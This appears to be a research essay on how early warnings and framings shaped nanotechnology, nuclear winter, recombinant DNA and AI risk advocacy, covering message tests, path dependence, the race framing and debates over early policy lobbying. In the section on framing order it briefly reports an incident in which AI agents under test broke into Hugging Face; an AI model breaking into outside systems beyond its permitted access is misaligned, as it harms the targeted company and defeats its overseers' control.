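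Phoenix and Drexler said that grey goo would take deliberate and difficult engineering, so it could not happen by accident, though they did not call it impossible. They said that cheap mass production of powerful weapons that don't replicate was a more serious danger. Press coverage left out most of this. *University of Toronto Magazine* reported that Drexler had "consigned the 'grey goo' scenario to myth" (University of Toronto Magazine). Drexler complained that an Australian newspaper had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it could produce a far more serious danger.

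The correction also came late. Drexler had described desktop factories in a technical book in 1992, but he said he should have presented them to the public sooner, to displace the image of swarming nanobugs. He also said he would have chosen a duller name than grey goo. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks.

According to the line above his article, "hysteria" had set back real discussion of nanotechnology, but in the text he spread the blame more widely. He had not expected swarms to dominate the popular picture, or the word "nanotechnology" to spread to a range of almost unrelated research. Scientists in those other areas did not want to be associated with grey goo, so they denied that the original ideas were possible. He thought the resulting polarisation had hindered research and debate.

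### How a frightening scenario could discredit a field

Stigma here means a bad reputation that attaches to a subject and rubs off on the people who work on it. Drexler's complaint implies that it spread like this:

1. A vivid but unlikely catastrophe becomes the first thing the public associates with a technology.
2. Scientists who depend on public money fear losing it, so they distance their own work from the catastrophe. The simplest way is to say that the machines behind it can't exist.
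3. The original research programme and the questions about its risks lose standing together. If assemblers are impossible, there is no reason to fund them and no reason to ask who might misuse them.

There is little evidence that the public associated nanotechnology with grey goo. In a British survey for a 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, only 29% of people said they had heard of nanotechnology, so most could not have made the association. Cobb and Macoubrie's national telephone survey of Americans, published the same year, found that most knew little or nothing about nanotechnology and that they expected more benefits than risks.

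But the mechanism can work without public alarm if scientists expect it. They had just watched European campaigners turn consumers against genetically modified food, and Phillips reported that observers already saw early signs of a similar reaction to nanotechnology. Drexler quoted Smalley as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare the country away from nanotechnology. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice, told Phillips that self-replicating machines were nothing to worry about and that many researchers weren't working on them anyway. Muehlhauser writes that the government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and sidelined his ideas in favour of more feasible chemistry and materials science.

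Questions about assemblers lost their standing, but questions about the toxicity of nanomaterials were still taken fairly seriously. Colvin conceded that ETC had raised valid concerns about the release of these materials into the environment, and she wanted about 10% of nanotechnology spending to go to toxicology, which then received a negligible share. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on the subject, later described in The Conversation how regulators, companies, campaigners and researchers had developed standards and partnerships together. He had helped to run this effort, so his favourable verdict should be treated with some caution. Still, concerns about a risk seem to have kept their standing if they were part of work that scientists were already doing.

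There is also little sign that fear of grey goo reduced funding for mainstream nanotechnology, though it may have harmed Drexler's own programme. Phillips put US research spending at £374 million in 2002 and £484 million in 2003, a rise of almost 30%, even though *Prey* had been published before 2003 and ETC called for a moratorium at the start of that year.

### Other explanations for the programme's failure

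The most damaging objection is that assemblers may not be feasible. Muehlhauser allows that this could entirely explain the programme's slow growth. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was possible, almost thirty years after *Engines of Creation*. Experimenters have had little success. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began a project in 2008 to test mechanosynthesis on diamond and dropped it after about ten months, having produced only a few poor images of the surface. His team had more success with silicon, but came nowhere near building an assembler. Nobody has built one, even though the 20 years that Joy allowed have passed.

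The timing also favours this explanation. Drexler's programme failed to attract significant money from the mid-1980s onwards, while grey goo only became widely known after 2000. Around 1990, physicists were already telling Joy that assemblers might not work. The later stigma from grey goo can't have caused those doubts, although it may have made it easier for scientists to stop listening.

Muehlhauser suggests that the early advocates' behaviour towards scientists is another possible cause. They wrote for a broad popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the attention given to ideas without strong scientific backing, and some wrongly suspected that these ideas had also attracted large sums of money. Chemists responded by trying to define who counted as a legitimate member of the field, which sociologists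 call boundary work.

Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. By a cryonicist's account, which may be biased, established cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and urged a state funeral board to investigate them. Cryonics had doubtful feasibility, early publicity and bad relations with scientists in neighbouring fields, but no scenario in which it destroyed the world, and it also stayed tiny. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a field can face such hostility and stay tiny without any equivalent of grey goo. Muehlhauser is very unsure whether the advocates' behaviour made a difference in either case.

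Early publicity also brought people into the field. Smalley, who became the most eminent critic of *Engines of Creation*, told Drexler that reading it in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. An assessment of Drexler's effect on the field would have to count both Smalley's work and his criticism.

Competition for money probably mattered too, but it is hard to separate from stigma. Drexler's vision had helped to excite politicians about nanotechnology, and The New Atlantis argued that they thought they were funding that vision. Most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists, who had an incentive to keep Drexler away even without his warnings. His talk of the end of life on Earth gave them another reason, because such warnings from a founder of the field did not help a programme promoted as a source of new industries.

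The meaning of "nanotechnology" also changed. Drexler says that he introduced the word, although a scientist in Tokyo had used it in 1974. During the 1980s and 1990s, other researchers acquired microscopes that could move single atoms, discovered carbon nanotubes, and adopted the word because they needed a name for work at this scale. By 2003 Drexler had begun to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" instead. The wider meaning meant that thousands of researchers shared a name with machines they had no plans to build, which gave them a reason to deny that such machines were possible.

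On this evidence, grey goo was probably not the main cause of the programme's failure. More plausibly, it reinforced an exclusion that money, bad relations and doubts about feasibility had already begun. Drexler's own diagnosis needs the same caution as anyone's account of why their programme failed, since it is easier to blame the phrase "grey goo" than problems with the chemistry.

### When stigma is a loss

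Some people who study global catastrophes have suggested that the failure of molecular nanotechnology may have been lucky, because the research most likely to lead to dangerous machines never happened. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* similarly argues that if the technology would be harmful overall, raising interest in it now could do harm by speeding it up. The page also warns that ill-considered early work on the risks could put others off the subject.

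Stigma around a dangerous technology can give the world more time by discouraging people from building it, but it can also leave the world less prepared when the technology arrives by discouraging research on how to keep it safe. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the stigma slows everyone. Drexler argued that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. If only the United States lost interest, it would have given up both the technology and the expertise to defend against it. If assemblers are impossible, however, the loss is small, perhaps some confusion and some time spent on the wrong risks.

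Showing that early advocates harmed a field through stigma requires establishing what work people stopped doing and whether that work was valuable. Both are unclear for nanotechnology because Drexler was promoting the technology while warning about its dangers, so damage to his reputation hurt both efforts.

### Nuclear winter and recombinant DNA

Nuclear winter is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, since the people who warned of it wanted to prevent something and were not trying to build anything. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight and make temperatures collapse worldwide. The technical paper he wrote with four colleagues appeared in *Science* almost two months later. By 1986 other scientists with more detailed climate models were predicting milder cooling.

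An apparent test came in January 1991, as war with Iraq began. Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests in South Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells. Skies darkened and temperatures fell around the Gulf, but little smoke reached the upper atmosphere, and Asia escaped the predicted disruption. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

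Critics have cited the Kuwait oil fires as evidence against nuclear winter ever since. The fires tested only one step in the argument, whether smoke from a large fire lifts itself into the stratosphere, and burning oil wells differ from burning cities. It is hard to tell how much the failed forecast harmed the field, because the Soviet Union collapsed in the same year and interest in nuclear war fell for reasons unrelated to Sagan. The damage was not permanent, and from 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others used newer climate models to argue again that a large nuclear war would cause severe cooling.

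The biologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research was a much more successful early warning. The research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, was new, and nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. At the Asilomar conference that followed, about 140 participants, most of them scientists, agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They decided that riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they postponed the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared.

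The biologists' warning about recombinant DNA caused some trouble. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months. But research went on, and the biologists kept their standing. It helped that they were leaders of the field and could stop doing the experiments that worried them. They could also describe those experiments, whereas Drexler was warning about a machine that might exist decades later. The institutes that paid for much of the work could make the rules a condition of funding. The Asilomar conference also kept its agenda narrow and left biological weapons largely aside, which made agreement easier but left out one of the worst dangers.

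### What differs for AI

Doubt about feasibility, which may explain nearly everything in the nanotechnology case, is much weaker for AI. Chatbots already hold conversations and AI systems write working software, whereas the assembler was only a design on paper. Critics therefore can't argue that the underlying machine is impossible, as Smalley did in the objection that did most to keep Drexler out. They can still call a particular catastrophe far-fetched, and the loss of human control over AI on a scale that threatens humanity remains a forecast.

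Warnings about AI have also come from inside the field. Heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In that respect they are more like the biologists of 1974 than like Drexler, although they did not stop work as the biologists did. Their companies depend more on investors and customers than on research grants, so they have less reason than Smalley to fear that frightening talk will cost them government funding, and more reason to fear binding rules.

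Stigma would also affect AI differently. Drexler promoted his technology and warned about it, so discrediting him slowed work on both the technology and its risks. In AI, companies build the systems while separate organisations do much of the campaigning for rules. If those campaigners came to look like cranks, legislators might stop listening to them while the companies carried on as before. That would be worse than in nanotechnology, where the delay to the technology might have made up for the lost work on its risks.

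## Whether early framings of AI risk persist

In 2004 Drexler tried to replace the grey goo scenario with a more accurate picture, but newspapers garbled it. People who worry about early AI advocacy expect similar trouble, because they think the first people to describe a problem determine which part of it everyone else treats as central. This is called framing. Someone who hears that AI might cause human extinction will want different laws from someone who hears that it makes biased loan decisions, or that China is about to win the AI race.

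### Path dependence

The economist Paul David made path dependence, in which changing course gets harder over time, famous with a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Offices kept QWERTY even after August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed of Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

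W. Brian Arthur, another economist, set out the logic in a 1989 model. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adopter makes a technology more useful to the next person. Someone who naturally prefers A compares

value of A = a + r × (earlier adopters of A)

value of B = b + r × (earlier adopters of B)

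where a is larger than b, and r is the gain from each earlier adopter. This person will choose B anyway once B's lead in adopters is greater than (a − b) / r.

Suppose some people value technology A at 5 more than B, others value B at 5 more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology raises its value to everyone by r. If r is 1, everyone chooses the leading technology once it is six adopters ahead, so its lead can only grow. This takes 36 choices on average, and the winner depends on who happened to arrive early. If r is only 0.1, the lead has to reach 51, which takes about 2,600 choices on average. If r is zero, lock-in never happens.

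In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found only weak evidence for the claim that QWERTY persisted even though Dvorak's keyboard layout was better. Dvorak seems to have been involved in the Navy tests of his layout, and a 1956 study for the US government found no advantage for it. BIT (2025), a British behavioural science company, still uses QWERTY to illustrate how early habits with AI could entrench an inferior standard. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY lasted because it was good enough, so its survival doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

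In 2000, the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to politics, where he thought increasing returns were especially common. Most political goals need many people to act together, so each person tends to back whatever they expect others to back. Laws bind people who would have preferred something else, and those who win power can use it to change the rules in their favour. Politics is also hard to understand, so people fit new events into the ideas they already hold.

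Pierson also thought that political choices were harder to reverse than market ones. A firm that sticks with a bad product loses customers to competitors, but a bad law has no competitors. Politicians care most about the next election, and the benefits of changing course often come after it. Constitutions are also designed to make change difficult.

Much of this applies to laws and agencies. Framings are easier to change, because people can start calling AI a security problem without passing a law. By Arthur's logic, a framing locks in only if each use of it makes the next use noticeably more attractive.

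### How a first impression could last

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why early framings might persist, based on its own difficulty in losing its association with earning to give. Most people who have heard of an organisation will only ever give it a little attention, so they keep their first impression. Journalists find old articles and draw on them for new ones. Names are hard to change, and 80,000 Hours says it would struggle to abandon the term "effective altruism" even if it came to dislike the term. A group that states its beliefs also attracts people who agree, which entrenches those beliefs.

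Recruitment is probably the most important of these for AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that members of the AI safety community joined because warnings of mortal danger moved them, and that this may make them unusual. If so, the field has filled with people who find the extinction argument persuasive and who may overestimate how well it persuades others.

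Early framings are less likely to persist through first impressions, because the public got its first impressions of AI risk from films and television, not from early advocates. In the focus groups behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had acknowledged that AI risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have prompted some of these references. Still, anyone who warned the public about dangerous machines after *Terminator* came out in 1984 was competing with an image people already had.

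### Extinction risk and present harms

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were drawing attention away from systems already in use. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar complaint. One said that vivid thought experiments made advanced AI very easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean it posed the greatest risk.

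By then, researchers and campaigners had divided into two camps. Those in AI ethics studied biased decisions, surveillance and working conditions, while those in AI safety studied loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The split became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who replied that the letter ignored existing harm.

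In June, a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* reports that a week later, the *Washington Post* ran an article in which critics thought people worried about AI catastrophe sounded "closer to a religion than research". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

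*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draws effort away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and companies can attract more money without anyone neglecting present harms. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend regulating themselves.

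Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's catastrophic risks makes individuals less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

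The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines in an earlier study | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1, p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
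| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2, p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2, p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Each p-value is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of effects Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only decrease, in Study 2, was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3.

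This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose which harm to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

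Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also found that a single text can change people's views. Of their 815 American participants, 97 read articles warning of severe risks from AI, and the views of this group shifted substantially. The others read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", but that wording made little or no difference. All participants answered right after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

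### Which framings win support

Many advocates now worry that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest and those about existential risk ranked lowest, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes. This method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked messages may persuade people.

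A British trial also found that extinction motivated people less than some other harms did. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Jobs came first in the American survey, so the best alternative to extinction seems to depend on the country or the method.

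The post also cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works there, and his colleagues cite the foundation as one source for the claim that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The reported drop is weak evidence until someone reconciles the figures.

Framing can also affect support for regulation directly. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it and raised support for subsidies. However, framing may affect the size of a majority more than whether one exists. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranged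 from 59% to 78% depending on how the question presented it. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so all of its wordings may have favoured oversight.

Later framings of AI risk seem to be doing well, which suggests that the extinction framing did not shut them out. For example, *UK Compass* tested several framings in Britain and found that only one, reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Green and Reform voters.

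### A race between nations

Safety advocates did not invent the idea of a national AI race, although some of them had been analysing races between development teams since at least 2013. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race was itself dangerous. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated the warning, arguing that a race, whether real or only perceived, made precautions and cooperation less likely. These early objections from people concerned about AI's risks made little visible difference. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that America should beat China through innovation and avoid "European-style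 regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) accuses officials and AI companies of using such language to limit regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites many recent critics of the race framing, including Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The race framing fits Arthur's model most closely. When American officials say they are in a race, Chinese officials have more reason to speed up, which makes the American claim more accurate. The framing has a large r because using it helps make it true.

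The framing of AI as a race with China has lasted among officials and companies, but it has not won over most voters. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most American voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters had similar results.

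Safety advocates may still have strengthened this framing by accident. The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that intelligence agencies will hear claims about what AI can do "ten times louder" than claims about its dangers. One article that Hou and colleagues used as a frightening text warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. A defence official could easily read that as a reason to build such AI first.

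### Regulation as a ban on open models

The claim that AI safety rules amount to a ban on open models spread in the autumn of 2023. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or modify it. In September Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people warning of catastrophe were giving ammunition to companies lobbying for a ban on open AI research. The day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published a statement calling it naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

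The framing came from critics, but it had some basis, since some safety researchers did want restrictions. It returned in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. American policy has since favoured open models under both parties. A July 2024 Commerce Department report advised monitoring them but not restricting them for the time being, and the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan encouraged them. LeCun's argument may have persuaded officials, or they may simply have concluded that open models were good for research and business. The policy is evidence that the framing persisted only if his argument influenced them.

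### Safety, security and the change of names

Around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes. Over about the next two years, the summits and both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

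A minister could change an institute's name with an announcement, and each host could choose its own title for a summit. This counts against the view that early framings of AI risk get locked in.

It is harder to tell whether "safety" was merely replaceable or had acquired a bad reputation. If it was replaceable, we would expect new governments and hosts to choose words that suited their own priorities. That explains India well, because it wanted to talk about development. It may also explain France, which used its summit to attract investment. Campaigners brought their own priorities to Paris too, and over 100 organisations signed *Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition's statement about AI's environmental damage.

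Britain looks more like a case of damage. The same government kept the institute and its work on the most serious risks, but dropped "safety" from its name and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It announced the changes three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. When Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US institute, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

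"Safety" had come to cover content moderation and bias as well as catastrophic risk, and the hostility seems to have been aimed mainly at the first two and at regulation in general. Neither government said it was tired of hearing about extinction. Early advocates for work on extinction risk may have been wrong to choose a word that others already used for other things, but they did not cause the quarrel over censorship.

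The security framing that replaced "safety" has a weakness too, since national-security testing of the most capable models was the least popular way of presenting oversight in the AI Policy Institute's poll, at 59%. The institutes have kept operating after "safety" was dropped from their names. By then they had staff, budgets and working relationships with AI companies, which are much harder to replace than a name.

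### Honesty and order

The EA Global speakers who described positive lock-in also warned that people simplify an idea as they pass it on. They said the original advice on earning to give had turned into "everyone should earn to give" and was now turning into "no one should".

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is probably the best example of positive lock-in in AI. It explicitly named extinction, and pollsters have reused it word for word. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which repeated the wording in its own survey, reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement and 26% disagreement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered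 more. Each use gives pollsters more reason to keep the wording, because changing it would prevent comparison with earlier results.

"AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative" argues that leaving extinction out of AI advocacy does lasting harm. Advocates might persuade a government to regulate AI because people can trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice. Companies could then solve that problem, satisfy the law and carry on building more powerful systems. To get the law changed, the advocates would have to win back officials' attention, convince them of a much larger danger, explain why they had kept quiet about it, and persuade everyone who had supported the law for its original purpose. The author has since added that the post no longer fully represents their views.

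One commenter replied that advocates can press for modest rules and also mention extinction, and doubted that officials would be shocked to learn that someone had held something back. Another compared two strategies, assuming an 80% chance that AI will improve slowly enough for governments to react. If modest rules have a 50% chance of preventing disaster in that case and none otherwise, they work 40% of the time. A strategy with a 5% chance in either case is much worse. The numbers are made up, but they show that the disagreement depends heavily on how fast one expects AI to improve.

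The message tests are mostly about which concern to put first, and advocates can choose an order while being honest about all of them. Engagious's script discussed people's concerns before moving on to the need for regulation. The researchers hadn't expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophic risks plausible, but adding one made "a real difference". Their example was the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Conservatives who heard about both present problems and future risks grudgingly accepted government regulation. These were focus groups with no control group, so the finding is only suggestive.

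"Extinction risk is not the right first sentence" also recommends starting with present harms, citing Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a law that now covers far more than the content she saw. Ministers can add new priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes without new legislation. An AI law with similar powers could begin with chatbots and children and later cover loss of control. Without such powers, extending it would require a new law, and the warning about leaving extinction out would fully apply.

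## Early advice against AI policy advocacy

For several years before 2023, some well-placed people in AI safety advised would-be lobbyists to wait. They expected policy to matter a great deal, but thought that nobody yet knew what to ask governments for and that asking for the wrong thing could do lasting harm.

### Flynn's 2017 post

Carrick Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group led by Nick Bostrom, and had been its main recruiter. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, September 2017), he reported "a wide consensus in the community", which he shared, that it was important not to propose concrete policy prematurely.

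Flynn thought clear policy recommendations would have to wait for progress on basic research questions, which were so poorly defined and so dependent on one another that ordinary research methods did not work on them. One example came from his colleague Ben Garfinkel. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or it might jump suddenly past human ability, and a policy that helps in one case may not help in the other. Flynn called the work of sorting out such questions "disentanglement research". He admitted that he had tried it and failed, and that he couldn't tell in advance who would be good at it.

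He urged the few people with this talent to get in touch, along with experts in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations and forecasting. He advised everyone else to build up their careers, get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to move at short notice, because he thought there might be very little time to act.

Flynn made a few exceptions. He thought governments could safely fund safety research, commit themselves to the common good and avoid arms races. He more tentatively suggested joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who had read a draft, objected that big new projects could leak information and politicise the issue, and said that subsidies for existing developers who accepted inspections might work better.

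Flynn has since marked the post "No longer endorsed" without giving a reason there. He later became a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and CSET's staff profile, *Carrick Flynn*, lists a publication on multilateral controls on semiconductor manufacturing. Because that is a concrete proposal to governments, he may have decided that the time to wait had passed. He may equally have stopped believing that research had to come first, or disliked how people used the post.

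### Four reasons for waiting

The main reason was that people didn't know which policies were good. Flynn asked whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether governments should fund more AI research or set up a national laboratory, and whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. He didn't think anyone could answer yet. He had also heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and government regulation might be bad and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. If they were right, people couldn't rely on ordinary political instincts to choose policies. These arguments are weak evidence, though, because clever people exploring a subject can argue plausibly for almost anything.

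Bad rules are also hard to undo. Flynn observed that it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law that somebody recently lobbied for and won. He added that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop, so he was wary of any proposal that might start one.

Clumsy outreach could also make policymakers less willing to listen to later advocates. 80,000 Hours considers a media campaign hard to reverse because of the first impressions it leaves. Funders later worried that policymakers would come to see people who care about the long-term future as unrealistic or unpleasant to work with. One commenter thought this risk would be easy to avoid, depending on who led the project. Flynn listed reputational risks among the topics that still needed research.

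The remaining worry was that attention might speed up AI. Flynn had heard a counter-intuitive argument that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. He didn't say why, but presumably the attention could encourage governments to race. 80,000 Hours similarly says that publicizing a dangerous technology to prompt countermeasures can alert people who would misuse it.

The same reason can also support advocacy, because governments were going to hear about AI even if safety advocates kept quiet. The forum commenter klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of Washington, replied to Flynn that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but had definitely noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks that month about AI's strategic importance.

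### The strongest objection at the time

klevanoff praised Flynn's post and agreed with most of it, but thought that the consensus against acting asked for a certainty that policy never offers. Confidence in most recommendations would always be fairly low, and more research would at some point cost more than it was worth. Meanwhile, people who cared less about rigour or welfare would be making policy. If early choices are hard to reverse, as Flynn said, that is also a reason to worry about the choices others make while safety advocates wait. In klevanoff's words, inaction would mean "the implementation of less considered policy".

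Influence is path-dependent too. People who offer advice early gain a standing that makes officials more likely to listen to them later, so an expert who waits for a good answer may find that nobody asks for it. klevanoff listed several further advantages of starting early:

- Advocates could introduce policymakers to AI as a question of safety before someone else introduced it as a military advantage.
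- Once a proposal was public, critics as well as supporters would work on improving it.
- Mistakes made early, if they were reversible, would teach advocates something while the stakes were still low.

The last point depends on knowing which mistakes are reversible. klevanoff conceded that people may not know this, and suggested research on path dependence in policymaking. klevanoff ended by asking people to consider how much uncertainty they would accept, and said the comment was not a call for immediate action.

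Other readers doubted that the research could ever do what Flynn wanted from it. One asked whether it was reasonable to expect the bottleneck to clear at all, and suggested that people start with small steps and learn from the results. Another, drawing on experience of the medical establishment, wrote that someone with years inside it could refute ten smart effective altruists' theories about how it works in minutes. The commenter argued that AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so people might learn more by working with them on less important issues than by thinking about them from Oxford. This is a good objection, because people who wait to know more before working with these institutions can delay learning what they need to know.

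klevanoff also predicted that AI would not stay neglected for long. China had already published its national plan, and a Washington think tank had set up an AI programme. Rules for the most advanced systems took longer to arrive, since American legislators did not take up frontier AI bills until 2024. In Europe, however, the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later.

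### The consultation rule

Flynn's advice applied to the whole field indefinitely, while 80,000 Hours gives a test for individual projects as a practical answer to the unilateralist's curse. 80,000 Hours advises people to describe a project to others who are informed about the field and, if possible, reach a shared view of its value. If a significant minority still expects the project to do significant harm, it advises dropping the project.

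The article dates from 2018, but 80,000 Hours revised it after FTX collapsed. The current wording may therefore be stricter than what readers saw before 2023.

The rule counts only people who expect harm, because someone who merely finds a project unpromising, and hasn't thought about it much, gives little reason to stop. The rule is still stricter than a majority vote. If two objectors out of five are enough to stop a project, and people's errors are the same as in the earlier examples, the group would stop about 18% of projects worth +1, compared with 3% under majority rule.

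The rule also doesn't specify who counts as informed. In a field of a few dozen people, the same handful will probably advise on every project, and their objections may be no more independent than their votes would be. The advice to consult comes with a recommendation to work in a field for one to three years before leading anything high-stakes. A newcomer who started following both in 2021 might not have begun serious advocacy until 2024.

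80,000 Hours knew that too much caution has downsides. It expected cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", to be the most likely to take it to heart. If that is right, the advice makes the average advocate worse by removing careful people from the field and leaving reckless ones.

### No consensus in 2021, and a list in 2023

Almost four years after Flynn's post, Luke Muehlhauser gave a similar account in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). Longtermists put great weight on humanity's long-run future. Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance but was writing for himself. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and reported "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm. The veterans did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk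 of catastrophe. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because there were more veterans.

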